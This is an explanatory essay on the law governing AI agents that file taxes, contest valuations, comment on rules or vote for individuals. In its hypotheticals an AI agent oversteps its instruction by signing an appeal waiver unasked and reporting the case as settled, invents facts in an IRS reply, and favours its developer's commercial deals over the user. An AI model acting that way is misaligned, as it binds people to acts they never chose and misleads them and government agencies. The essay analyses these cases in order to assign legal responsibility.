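# AI agents that perform legally binding civic acts for individuals

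## What it means to hand a civic act to software

A civic act is something an individual does to meet a duty to the state, claim something from it, or take part in its decisions. Filing a tax return, applying for a benefit and voting are all civic acts. People have long done these things on their own or with the help of a paid professional. Some now use an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file system. Agents already prepare tax returns, fill in government forms and write comments on proposed regulations, and a few writers propose that agents should also cast votes.

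Most of what a person does on a government website, such as looking up a passport office's opening hours, has no legal effect. An act is legally binding when it creates a debt, a claim, a sworn statement, an entry in an official record or a counted vote. The person it binds is the principal. Principals often act through a legal agent, someone the law recognises as able to change the principal's legal position, such as a lawyer who settles a client's case. Software engineers borrowed the word "agent", but the name does not give a program this legal status, so a program may fill in a form perfectly and still be unable to bind anyone.

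Suppose a self-employed homeowner named Ruth turns to the same AI agent four times in one year. In the spring she has to file a federal income tax return. Soon afterwards the county raises its valuation of her house for property tax, and she wants to contest it. Later a federal agency proposes a rule that would affect her trade, and she wants to comment. The fourth occasion is an election in November.

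These tasks are much the same for the software, which reads documents, writes text or ticks boxes, and sends the result to an official address. Legally, they have little in common. The return settles what Ruth owes, and she signs it under penalty of perjury. The objection opens a dispute over a figure in an official record. Her comment joins the public record of the proposed rule, and the agency has to consider it, but it creates no debt or claim. Voting is the usual example of a personal act, which counts in law only if the person concerned performs it.

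### Degrees of handing over

"The agent did my taxes" could describe any of six arrangements.

| Degree | What happens to Ruth's tax return | Legal question that arises |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | The agent sets out when a spare room counts as a home office. Ruth does the rest. | Who bears the loss if the explanation is wrong? |
| Drafts | The agent lists deductions with a justification for each. Ruth copies the ones she wants. | Did Ruth check the facts that only she could know? |
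| Fills in | The agent enters the figures on the official form and stops. | Has the maker of the software become a tax preparer, with a preparer's duties? |
| Submits after approval | The agent shows Ruth the finished return and sends it when she agrees. | What must Ruth have seen for her approval to count as a signature? |
| Submits alone | The agent sends the return under an instruction that Ruth gave in January. | Can a person sign in advance for a document that does not yet exist? |
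| Decides what to submit | The agent chooses whether to claim the deduction, or to amend last year's return as well, and acts. | Which decision of Ruth's can the law hold her to? |

Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver steps in only to clear an obstacle, supply a password or sign off on a consequential step. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

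"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before each action. If that is right, a legislature can require agents to get a person's approval before every tax filing, however good the models become.

Feng and colleagues' scale measures how involved the user is, while the six degrees measure how much of the legal act the software performs. Ruth might spend a whole evening going over her return with the agent and then let it submit the return, or she might submit it herself without reading any of it. She is less involved in the second case, but that filing is more conventional.

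Feng and colleagues worry that users who have stopped paying attention may rubber-stamp whatever appears, and that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. The second problem is somewhat smaller for civic acts, because the law specifies which step is consequential, such as signing, filing or casting a ballot. But rubber-stamping is probably a bigger problem for them. The important choice in Ruth's return may be to treat the spare room as an office, and by the time she is asked to approve the return, that choice is one number among hundreds.

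*We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) splits autonomy into who starts a task and how far the agent goes before it checks back with a human. Suppose Ruth once told her agent to keep her housing costs down. When the county's valuation notice arrives, the agent files an objection that nobody asked for, though the form may have left it almost nothing to decide. The county would receive the same form if Ruth had asked for the objection and left every argument to the agent.

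Problems arise earlier on the scale for the comment and the vote than for the tax return. A return has a correct answer, or at least a defensible range of them, that doesn't depend on what Ruth would like, so an agent that works it out without consulting her may do her no harm. But a comment supporting or opposing a rule is supposed to convey what she thinks. If the agent decides what to say, the comment may be well argued without reflecting anyone's opinion. For a vote, explaining the ballot is unobjectionable, and a draft is like the marked-up list that many voters take with them, but filling in the ballot runs into rules about who may mark it. Mistakes also differ in whether they can be undone. Ruth can amend a return or withdraw an objection, but she can't retrieve a counted ballot by switching off the agent.

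### Authentication, authorization, attestation and audit

People discussing agents and government often confuse four words. Even specialists use some of the vocabulary loosely. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, says that many of its terms "lack a single, consistent definition". The plain meanings are enough for Ruth's case.

Authentication is checking that a person or system is who or what it claims to be. Ruth authenticates herself to the tax agency's website by typing a password and a code from her phone. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated person or system may do. The county's portal lets Ruth contest the valuation of her own house but not her neighbour's. An attestation is a formal statement, often under penalty of perjury, that something is true or that someone authorised it, such as the declaration above the signature line on Ruth's tax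 return. In an audit two years later, an examiner who doubts her home-office deduction wants to know who entered it and what Ruth saw before she agreed. Answering this requires an audit trail, the records from which an outsider can reconstruct who authorised, prepared, approved and submitted the return.

Any of these can work while the others fail. If Ruth gives the agent her password, the login succeeds and the website records the agent's actions as Ruth's. This is impersonation, in which software acts through a person's own login. The alternative is a delegation credential, a signed digital record that names the principal, the AI agent, what the agent may do and until when. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invited comment on how existing identity standards might apply to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper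 explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one aim is logging that lets an action be traced to the software that performed it, and then to the human who delegated the permission.

Good logs could prove that the agent sent the return with Ruth's permission, but they would not show whether she believed the figures in it, so they could not replace her attestation. Today an agency usually has less evidence than that. Parazzoli and Monge point out that it cannot see the prompt, audit the agent's reasoning, or tell whether the citizen intended what was submitted in her name.

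### Why people want the help

The usual explanation is administrative burden, which Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divide into three kinds of cost in *Administrative Burden* (2014). Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and renewals. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the sense of losing control over one's affairs. For Ruth, working out the rules on home offices is a learning cost, finding comparable house sales is a compliance cost, and any dread she feels about a hearing at the county office is a psychological cost.

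These burdens help determine who receives benefits. In the research that Moynihan and colleagues collected, Social Security and Medicare reached nearly everyone eligible, while food stamps reached about two-thirds and Medicaid between 50% and 70%. Programmes for people on low incomes have to separate the eligible from the ineligible, which creates much of the paperwork. Part of the shortfall comes from people not knowing what they can claim. Among people who qualified for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax credit for low-paid workers, 43% had not heard of it and 33% wrongly thought they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax service produced a 41% increase in take-up among people who had not initially claimed, and in a field experiment simple reminders worked better than complicated ones. Voting shows a similar pattern, with turnout 3% to 7% higher in states that let people register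 on election day than in states that made them register weeks ahead.

Human helpers already lower these costs. Moynihan and colleagues cite evidence that tax preparers and trade unions raise take-up by passing on information. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, go through the three kinds of cost and match each to what an AI agent can do:

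- On learning costs, an agent can put regulations into plain language, test a person's data against the eligibility rules and keep watch for entitlements she has never heard of.
- On compliance costs, it can write the legal text, work through a confusing portal, assemble the supporting documents and track deadlines.
- On psychological costs, it can keep the history of a case so that nobody has to explain it again, check on progress, and deal with rejections and follow-up calls.

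This list, read alongside the six degrees, helps explain why people might ask an agent for more than explanations. An agent that only explains can remove most of Ruth's learning costs. To avoid the compliance costs, she must let it fill in forms and send them. Her dread of dealing with the county goes away only if she lets the agent deal with it while she isn't watching. Some stigma would remain even then. Among likely eligible people who were not receiving food stamps, 27% said they would not apply, and their reasons included not wanting to depend on handouts and not wanting others to see them shopping with the stamps. An agent could spare them the welfare office, which they also wanted to avoid, but other shoppers could still see them using the stamps.

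Removing burden is not always a gain. Moynihan and colleagues say that burdens often serve legitimate purposes, and that their level is often a deliberate political choice. Reading a tax return before signing it is tedious, but it is how the signer learns what she is swearing to. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) describes burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality. An agent leaves the requirement in place and moves the work to a private product. If good agents are cheap, people who now give up may get through, but if they are expensive, people who can afford them will have the kind of advantage that an accountant gives today.

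### How far practice had got by late 2026

People already ask AI for help with government matters. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Government services and civic obligations made up nearly twenty times as large a share of Americans' non-work AI conversations as of their non-work time. About half of these conversations took place outside office hours. The ratio is so high partly because people spend very little time on such chores. Schmitz and colleagues, citing the same study, put government matters at about 1% of requests to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Of those requests, about 40% concerned licences, fines, fees and taxes, 26% civic obligations and participation, and 15% social services, according to *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*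 (Armstrong, 2026). All the uses Armstrong describes involve explaining or preparing.

Drafting is also common. Schmitz and colleagues gathered 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in submissions to AI. In almost all of them, people had a chatbot write the text and handled the rest themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were "not yet evident", though an agent that fills in a short structured form leaves few traces for an official to notice.

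Websites are part of the obstacle. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of 166 countries, compared how well chatbots describe public services with how well agents can reach them. The agents had to find the official site and get as far as they could towards ordering a birth certificate, stopping wherever the site asked for a login. Chatbots outscored agents in every country, by an average of 2.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two scores come from different tasks and marking schemes, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size. Most countries scored zero for interfaces built for machines. Newer models will probably cope better with badly built pages, but they may not get past sites that block automated browsers. A binding act begins roughly at the login page, where the test stopped, so Ruth's agent may be unable to file anything even in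 a country with a high score.

Governments are building their own agents, and Ukraine's Diia.AI already carries out some services through a chat window. The US portal America.gov, which opened in September 2026, answers questions about benefits but cannot yet file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Government systems still rarely deal directly with citizens' own agents. Australian officials expect such dealings to come, but Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) quotes the tax office's chief information officer as saying government services are still "a long way" from that point.

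## How the law lets one party act for another, and whether software can be that party

Suppose the county's website lets Ruth's agent through. She has told it to "sort out my property tax" and left it to do so. The county now values her house at $420,000, though recent sales nearby suggest it is worth about $370,000. The agent finds an offer on the portal to lower the figure to $410,000 immediately if the owner waives her right to appeal. It signs the waiver in Ruth's name and reports that the matter is settled. Ruth learns about the waiver a week later.

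Courts have long had rules for papers that a human helper signs, so it is easiest to start with the same waiver, with Ruth's brother Paul acting instead of the AI agent.

### How one person comes to act for another

In the United States, agency law comes mainly from court decisions. Lawyers usually look it up in the Restatement, a summary that courts often follow although it is not a statute. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency begins when one person shows another that she wants him to act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees. Ruth can make Paul her agent in a phone call. The definition does not require a contract, as Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. Ruth must be able to give Paul instructions and to dismiss him, but she doesn't have to watch every step.

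The law sometimes requires a signed document as evidence of an agent's authority. Without one, the principal is normally not bound by what the agent signs, even if the principal gave the instruction orally. A principal cannot delegate some acts at all, such as voting in most places.

Paul's agreement makes him an agent but doesn't settle what he may do. He has actual authority for an act if, when he does it, he reasonably believes that Ruth wants it, based on what she has told him. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays one courier $150 when others charge $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned price, but the urgency probably makes the choice reasonable, so the employer has to pay. A principal who grants wide discretion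 is bound by the agent's reasonable acts even if she later regrets granting it.

"Sort out my property tax" is a broad instruction that easily covers collecting sales figures and filing an objection. Paul would find it harder to argue that it covers the waiver, because he gave up a possible $50,000 cut in the valuation for a certain $10,000 cut, and he could have phoned Ruth first. He would have a better argument if she had told him she wanted the matter settled by Friday.

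Agency law also protects outsiders such as the county, which did not hear that conversation. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that he may act for her. Paul cannot create it by announcing that he speaks for Ruth. But if Ruth wrote to the county that Paul was handling her property tax, the county may be able to hold her to the waiver even though she had privately told him never to sign one. Under a related rule, a principal who said nothing may still be liable if she carelessly let an outsider believe the agent had authority and the outsider was harmed by relying on that belief.

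Ruth can also approve the waiver afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as one-sided assent to an earlier unauthorised act, and it binds the principal as if the agent had actual authority all along. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states), sets a demanding test. The principal must have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" while knowing all the relevant events. If Ruth pays the slightly lower bill without having heard of the waiver, she has not ratified it under this test.

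The same court has held that a supposed principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was an agent or claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes the case, a lawsuit over an unlawful advertising text that a firm called AC Referral had sent. The plaintiff sued five other defendants instead of AC Referral, arguing that they had ratified the text.

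Paul also owes Ruth duties. Loyalty requires him to act for her benefit in everything connected with the task, so he may not take a payment from the county's side, represent the county against her, or use her financial details for his own ends. Care, as Desai and Riedl explain, requires the competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, and more if he has special skills. He must also stay within his actual authority and obey her lawful instructions. If he breaches these duties, Ruth has a claim against him, but the breach doesn't necessarily undo what he did. If he had apparent authority and acted carelessly, the county may keep its waiver while Ruth tries to recover her loss from him.

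### Powers of attorney

Paul's practical problem is proving to a clerk that Ruth sent him. A power of attorney solves this by putting her grant of authority in writing. In the United States, state law governs these documents, and many states have enacted a version of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute.

The holder of a power of attorney does not have to be a lawyer. The Wyoming Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2017) defines an agent as "a person granted authority to act for a principal", whatever the document calls that person. The definition includes co-agents, successors and anyone to whom the agent delegates. The model statute defines "person" broadly to include companies, trusts and public bodies as well as human beings.

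Ruth can make the grant general or limited, and a general grant may be wider than she expects. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), general authority over taxes lets the agent prepare, sign and file property tax returns, "petitions regarding tax matters", and other tax documents, including offers, consents and waivers. A power of attorney that merely mentions taxes would therefore let Paul waive her appeal, which the phone call probably would not. These powers apply unless the document provides otherwise, so Ruth could instead authorise him to contest this year's valuation of her house and forbid him to settle or waive anything without her written approval.

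People often sign powers of attorney in case they become unable to manage their own affairs. Under the older rule in the Restatement, however, the agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity, unless a written document provides otherwise. A power that continues after the principal loses capacity is called durable. According to vLex's *General Provisions*, a reprint of Colorado's version of the uniform act, every power made under the act is durable unless it states that incapacity ends it.

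Ruth may revoke Paul's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, except in a few arrangements where the authority secures a debt or similar interest. The revocation takes effect when Paul has notice of it. But his apparent authority can last until the county no longer has reason to think he acts for her, so Ruth should tell the county too. If she had used an AI agent that logs in as her, the county would have no record of an appointment to cancel, and she would have to change her password to end the agent's access.

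A third party that receives a valid power of attorney cannot simply refuse it. If the principal has acknowledged the power, normally before a notary, Michigan law gives the recipient seven business days to accept it or ask for specified proof, such as a certification or a lawyer's opinion. The recipient may not demand a different form. The duty is narrower in West Virginia's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, which applies it only to powers that follow the statute's own form and to military ones. Grounds for refusal under the model statute include knowing that the agent's authority has ended and believing in good faith that the document is invalid or does not cover the act. Federal agencies can set their own requirements, as the IRS does with Form 2848.

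### The person requirement

If Ruth named her AI agent in a notarised power of attorney, a clerk would have good grounds for refusing it, because the statutes require a person. The Restatement also rules out software. Powell quotes its comment that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an ...". The comment treats programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them and groups them with animals and inanimate objects.

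To act for another in law, a party needs the capacity to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Intelligence matters little. Under the Restatement, any person can ordinarily receive the power to act for another, and even a teenager who could not safely make her own contracts may make one for her employer. Companies have the necessary capacity because a statute grants it. An AI agent may know far more about property tax than the person using it and still lack that capacity, so nobody takes on a duty when it replies "I'll take care of it". Desai and Riedl likewise point out that software cannot give the consent that the definition of agency requires from both parties.

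Powell thinks the law should change. He argues that the comment was written with only simple programs that follow fixed instructions in mind, and that systems able to respond to unplanned situations deserve separate treatment. The comment describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", which he reads as leaving room for this. An article in Communications of the ACM reaches a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. It argues that treating programs as legal agents would protect the people who use them and deal with them, because the whole developed body of agency law would then apply.

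The protective argument has some force. If Ruth's software were her legal agent, she could argue that the waiver was outside its authority, as she could with Paul. But much of agency law consists of duties, and whoever breaks them must be able to pay. Paul has savings and a reputation, while a program has neither. If the county couldn't hold Ruth to the waiver, it would have a claim against a program with no money. Desai and Riedl fear that personhood would mainly shield companies. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal rejected in 2024.

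Powell's fallback is a limited liability company with no human members, so that software controls a body the law already recognises as a person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described ways to set one up, but Powell concedes that state legislatures could easily amend their company statutes to stop this. Ruth would probably be better served by a more ordinary arrangement, in which she gives a power of attorney to an established company and the company uses an AI agent as its tool. The company would owe her loyalty and care, and she could sue it. The commercial obstacle is that software companies' terms of service tend to disclaim responsibility for errors.

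### Software as the user's instrument

Commercial law took a different approach long before chatbots. When computers began placing orders with other computers, legislators decided that a contract was valid even if no human had looked at it, and they treated the computer's message as coming from the person who used the computer.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 calls such a program an "electronic agent", although it is not an agent in the legal sense. Under section 7001(h) of title 15 of the US Code, a contract or other record keeps its legal effect even if an electronic agent helped create it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable to someone. The provision covers only transactions in "business, consumer, or commercial affairs", and a separate section leaves agencies free to set standards and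 formats for what people file with them, so a waiver of a tax appeal is probably outside it.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), which nearly every state has adopted, is broader. Its definition of a transaction includes "governmental affairs". Section 14, on automated transactions, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. This helps the county if the waiver is part of a bargain in which Ruth gets a lower valuation in return for not appealing. It helps the county less if the law treats the waiver as a one-sided declaration. Section 9 may matter more to Ruth. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment, what her electronic agent does counts as her act. The legal effect of the record or signature depends on the context and on other law. UETA applies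 only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and it lets public bodies decide which electronic records they accept.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislatures. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 has the clearest rule in any of these texts on attributing an automated system's actions. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an action, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system to take it, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

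When several people are involved in a system, the user may be hard to identify. UNCITRAL's official guide defines the user as the person with the strongest link to the action. The factors it lists are who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and the practices of the trade. Ruth deployed her agent, gave it the task, and got the lower valuation. The developer had more control over how the agent works, but it did not request any action concerning her house. Ruth is very likely the user, and the guide does not require her to have known about each operation.

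Countries that find this harsh can adopt the optional Article 8, which softens it. Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

The Model Law covers only forming and performing contracts. UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) states that the law does not try to govern the use of automation outside contracts, though the guide suggests that the law's principles may offer guidance there. A court deciding about Ruth's waiver could use Article 7 as an analogy, but no enacted version of it would apply directly to a tax filing.

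### Control and divided loyalty

Treating the software as an instrument settles whose act it was, but does little to ensure that the software works as it should. Agency law tries to ensure that agents act properly through duties and penalties, and scholars disagree about how far these can apply to software.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sees familiar problems in AI agents, since they have information their users don't, have discretion, may serve somebody else, and may pass work on to other agents. He doubts that the familiar remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. His point about incentives is hard to dispute. Paul hesitates over the waiver partly because he would have to face Ruth afterwards and might be sued. Desai and Riedl agree that legal penalties do not discipline software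 as they discipline people.

They are more hopeful about monitoring and limits. They propose using agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and meeting it through engineering. A human agent who has been told to report back can disobey much more easily than a program can. Much of their case concerns application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends another a fixed set of requests. An AI agent cannot buy blueberries unless the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop can restrict what any agent can do.

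A county could apply this idea by letting its interface accept an objection from software but require the owner's own confirmation for a waiver. That would be a firmer limit than any instruction Ruth could give Paul. Two things weaken the comparison with shopping. First, Jordan and colleagues found that most governments still lack interfaces built for machines, so an agent will often work through the pages meant for people, where anyone who has logged in can use the waiver button. Second, credit-card companies protect online buyers when something goes wrong, but nobody does the same for a homeowner who has waived her appeal.

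Monitoring also leaves Ruth with some of the work she wanted the agent to do. A pause before the waiver would take a minute of her time, but she would have to know that $410,000 was a poor offer, and she went to the agent because she didn't know such things. Kolt's worry about speed and scale matters less for one waiver than for an agent that gives her fifty decisions to make in an evening.

Agency law usually assumes one principal, one agent and an outsider. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies that build and market AI agents do not fit this model. She calls them shadow principals because they have persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete, influence over an agent that appears to act for the user alone. In her view, agency law's current tools are inadequate for dealing with these companies, and courts and legislators should adapt them.

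Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Making the AI agent better at following instructions would not prevent this, because it did what the user asked and stayed within her limit.

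Ruth's waiver could have a similar cause. Her agent's developer might also sell valuation software to counties, or might have trained the agent to close cases quickly because long disputes use a lot of computing. In either case, the agent would be biased towards settling in a way Ruth didn't choose and can't see.

The Restatement has rules for agents with more than one principal, and applying them to Ruth's case supports much of Lee's argument. Co-principals appoint an agent together for the same matter, which Ruth and the developer never did. A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work, so the developer would first have to be Ruth's agent. The consent rule seems closer to her case, but it applies to agents, and the software can't be one, while the developer will deny being one. The rule lets an agent act despite a conflict of interest if he acts in good faith, discloses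 the facts that would affect the principal's judgement, and obtains her consent to a specific act or to a type of act she could expect. A sentence in the terms of service about "commercial partners" would hardly meet that standard.

A developer can influence an agent without betraying its user. If the agent refuses to invent a leaking roof to lower the valuation, the developer has overridden Ruth's wishes, but nobody has wronged her. A human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions either. Lee's category is most useful where the developer gains at the user's expense, and a workable rule would have to separate those cases from ordinary safety limits. UNCITRAL's guide recognises that people now use systems that others design and operate, but the Model Law leaves the relationship between user and provider to other law. Ruth would therefore keep whatever claim she has against the developer,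 though the Model Law would not help her make it.

### Who is bound by the waiver

| Who signs, and on what theory | Does the waiver bind Ruth? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paul, on the phone call alone | Probably not, because he had little reason to think she wanted it | Ruth told the county that Paul was acting for her, or approved the waiver knowing its terms |
| Paul, under a general power over taxes like Michigan's | Probably yes | A written limit on waivers in the document that the county saw |
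| The AI agent as a legal agent, as Powell proposes | Probably not, for the same reason as with Paul | Ruth led the county to believe that the program had authority |
| The AI agent as Ruth's instrument | Probably yes | A rule on mistakes, or a law that requires the owner to sign personally |
| The AI agent as her instrument, with a rule like Article 8 | Yes, unless she could not have expected the waiver and the county should have realised this | Evidence of what the county knew |
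| A company that holds Ruth's power of attorney and uses an AI agent | Yes, if the power covers waivers | The wording of the power; Ruth may have a claim against the company for carelessness |
| The AI agent with its developer as shadow principal, as Lee describes | Lee's argument does not by itself release her | A new rule that makes the developer answer to Ruth, or to the county |

Ruth has less protection if the software is her tool than if her brother acts as her agent. An agent's authority has limits, and an unreasonable act may fall outside them. A tool has no authority to exceed, so whatever it does counts as her own act. People who object to calling software an agent often want to keep humans responsible, and the instrument theory, which treats software as a tool, achieves that. It also puts the risk of a vague instruction on the person who gave it, who may be the one least able to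 foresee how the software will carry it out.

Courts have ways to soften this. Under UETA, the effect of an attributed signature depends on the surrounding circumstances, and the law of mistake sometimes releases a person from a document she did not intend. Ruth's intent is hard to establish because she never thought about a waiver. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a user's state of mind would be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which she started it. It dropped the idea and left the question to judges. On that approach, Ruth's best evidence would be her five-word instruction, but the county's lawyer would point out that it contains no limit.

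Article 8 would help her less than it seems to. She could show fairly easily that she did not expect the waiver, but she would struggle to show that the county knew this, because the agent got access by using her login and the county saw only a homeowner accepting an offer. If the agent had identified itself as software, or had filed a detailed objection and then abandoned it four minutes later, the county might have had reason to question the acceptance.

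Ratification also fits badly because a program that signs as Ruth does not claim to be her agent, so under the Ninth Circuit's approach there may be nothing for her to ratify. A judge could still find that she adopted the waiver if she read it and then accepted the lower tax bill. Ruth should therefore write to the county as soon as she finds out, reject the waiver, and ask for the old valuation and her right to appeal back.

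## Signatures, sworn statements and acts a person must perform in person

Ruth's agent accepted the county's offer by typing her name into a box and clicking "Sign". The county's record would look the same if Ruth had done it herself. People normally take a signature to mean that the signer has seen the document and agrees to it, and on many official forms the signer also vouches that it is true. Software can easily enter a signature, but that is only part of what the law requires.

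### What a signature does

A handwritten signature has four basic functions, according to UNCITRAL's *Introduction to the Law of Electronic Signatures*. It identifies a person, connects her with the content of a document, shows that she intends to accept its obligations or endorse it as her own, and proves that she was in a certain place at a certain time. *The Signature in Law* also lists a cautionary function: having to sign makes people pause, because they know that signing has consequences.

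A person who signs a document vouches for its truth only if the text above the signature line includes a declaration to that effect. A delivery receipt for a parcel has no such declaration. A tax return does, and a person who signs it knowing it is false can go to prison.

The legal requirements for an electronic signature are fairly easy to meet. A United Nations report describes Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce as the most widely used legislative test. A signature method passes if it identifies the person, indicates her approval of the information and is sufficiently reliable. The law firm Proskauer writes that even a click on "I Agree" may be enough if the user had notice of the terms and assented to them.

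| Method | Does it identify Ruth? | Does it show that she meant to sign? | Does it tie her to the exact text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed name | Weakly, since anyone can type it | Yes, if the box is plainly for signing | Only if the website keeps a reliable copy |
| Click | Only through the login behind it | Yes, if the button has a clear label | Only if the website keeps a reliable copy |
| PIN, as on electronic tax returns | It shows that someone knew the secret number | Yes, if the screen explains that entering it signs the form | No, because the same PIN works on any text |
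| Cryptographic signature, which software computes from the document and a secret key | It shows that someone used a key registered to her | Only if she had to do something to release the key | Yes, because changing one character makes the check fail |

A signature made by any of these methods attests that the contents are true only if a declaration goes with it. The cryptographic signature is by far the best at showing that the text has not changed since signing, but it is no better than a click at showing that Ruth read it. An agent that has her password, PIN or key can use any of the four methods, and the record will then contain good evidence of an intention she may never have had.

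### Penalty of perjury and false statements

In 1976, Congress removed the need to swear to a written statement before a notary or other official for most federal purposes. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a written declaration has the same force as a sworn one if the person signs it "as true under penalty of perjury" and dates it. The statute's model wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746*, has the signer declare "that the foregoing is true and correct". The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* confirms that prosecutors can treat a false declaration of this kind as perjury, even where no law required the person to swear.

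Accepting a written declaration in place of an oath before a notary was convenient for people, and it also removed the one step that software could not perform. An AI agent can fill in the declaration's wording, a name and a date.

A person commits perjury only if she willfully states something important that she does not believe to be true. A second federal crime, under section 1001 of title 18, covers far more statements. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* lists five elements: the defendant made a statement, it was false, it was material, she made it knowingly and willfully, and it concerned a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the agency, even if nobody there ever reads it. The statement need not be sworn, written or required by law. A violation of section 1001 carries up to five years in prison.

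Ruth's comment on the proposed federal rule therefore falls under section 1001 even though it is unsworn. Section 1001 generally doesn't cover her objection to the county's valuation, where state law governs false statements. For a false tax return, prosecutors generally prefer a separate tax offence that applies to returns signed under penalty of perjury. In tax cases, they normally use section 1001 for false statements made to the IRS, the federal tax agency, during an audit or investigation.

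### An invented fact in an unread form

Suppose the IRS writes to Ruth about her home-office deduction. Her agent drafts a reply stating that she meets clients in the spare room three days a week and that nobody sleeps there. Ruth told it neither, and her niece stays in the room most weekends. The agent filled the gaps with details that such replies usually contain. Ruth taps "Approve" without opening the draft.

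A person who signs a letter containing a false statement without knowing what it says hasn't lied in the ordinary sense, but the law does not always excuse people who fail to read what they sign. The AI agent can't commit the crime of making a false statement, because it isn't a person.

In *United States v. Puente* (1993), a contractor signed a federal housing form certifying that he had no felony conviction, although he had one. The first copy he signed was a reduced photocopy that was very hard to read, so officials gave him a full-size form and asked whether he had read it and was willing to sign. He signed again, and later said he had never read it. Prosecutors had no evidence that he knew what it contained. The Fifth Circuit still upheld his conviction under section 1001, agreeing with the trial judge that he had been reckless about whether the form was accurate and had signed it unread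 to avoid finding out.

In *United States v. Frank Squires* (1971), decided under a firearms statute, the Second Circuit ordered a new trial for a man who had signed a false certification in a gun shop. Squires signed the form as a favour to an acquaintance who had no identification with him. It certified that certain federal statutes did not bar the signer from receiving a gun, but Squires had a conviction that did bar him. He said he hadn't read the form because customers were waiting behind him. If that was true, a jury could find that he acted knowingly only if he had deliberately avoided reading the form and reading it would have made him aware of a high probability that the certification was false. The court added that a jury could infer deliberate avoidance if the seller or the form had unambiguously alerted the signer to the need to read first.

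Ruth would fail the second half of that test, because a glance at the letter would have reminded her of her niece. Her case depends on why she didn't look. If the app displayed only "Your reply is ready" and she assumed the reply repeated figures she had already checked, she was careless, which is not enough for this crime. If the app warned her that it had guessed how she uses the room and asked her to check, and she tapped past the warning, she starts to resemble Puente. Her position would be worse still if she had caught the agent inventing things before and preferred not to know what it had written this time.

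The Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully* links recklessness with consciously avoiding the facts or intending to deceive the government. This qualifies its stricter-sounding statement that ignorance is no excuse "when the means of ascertaining truthfulness are available", as they are for someone with an unopened letter on her phone. The department has also accepted since 2014 that "willfully" in section 1001 requires the defendant to know that the conduct is unlawful.

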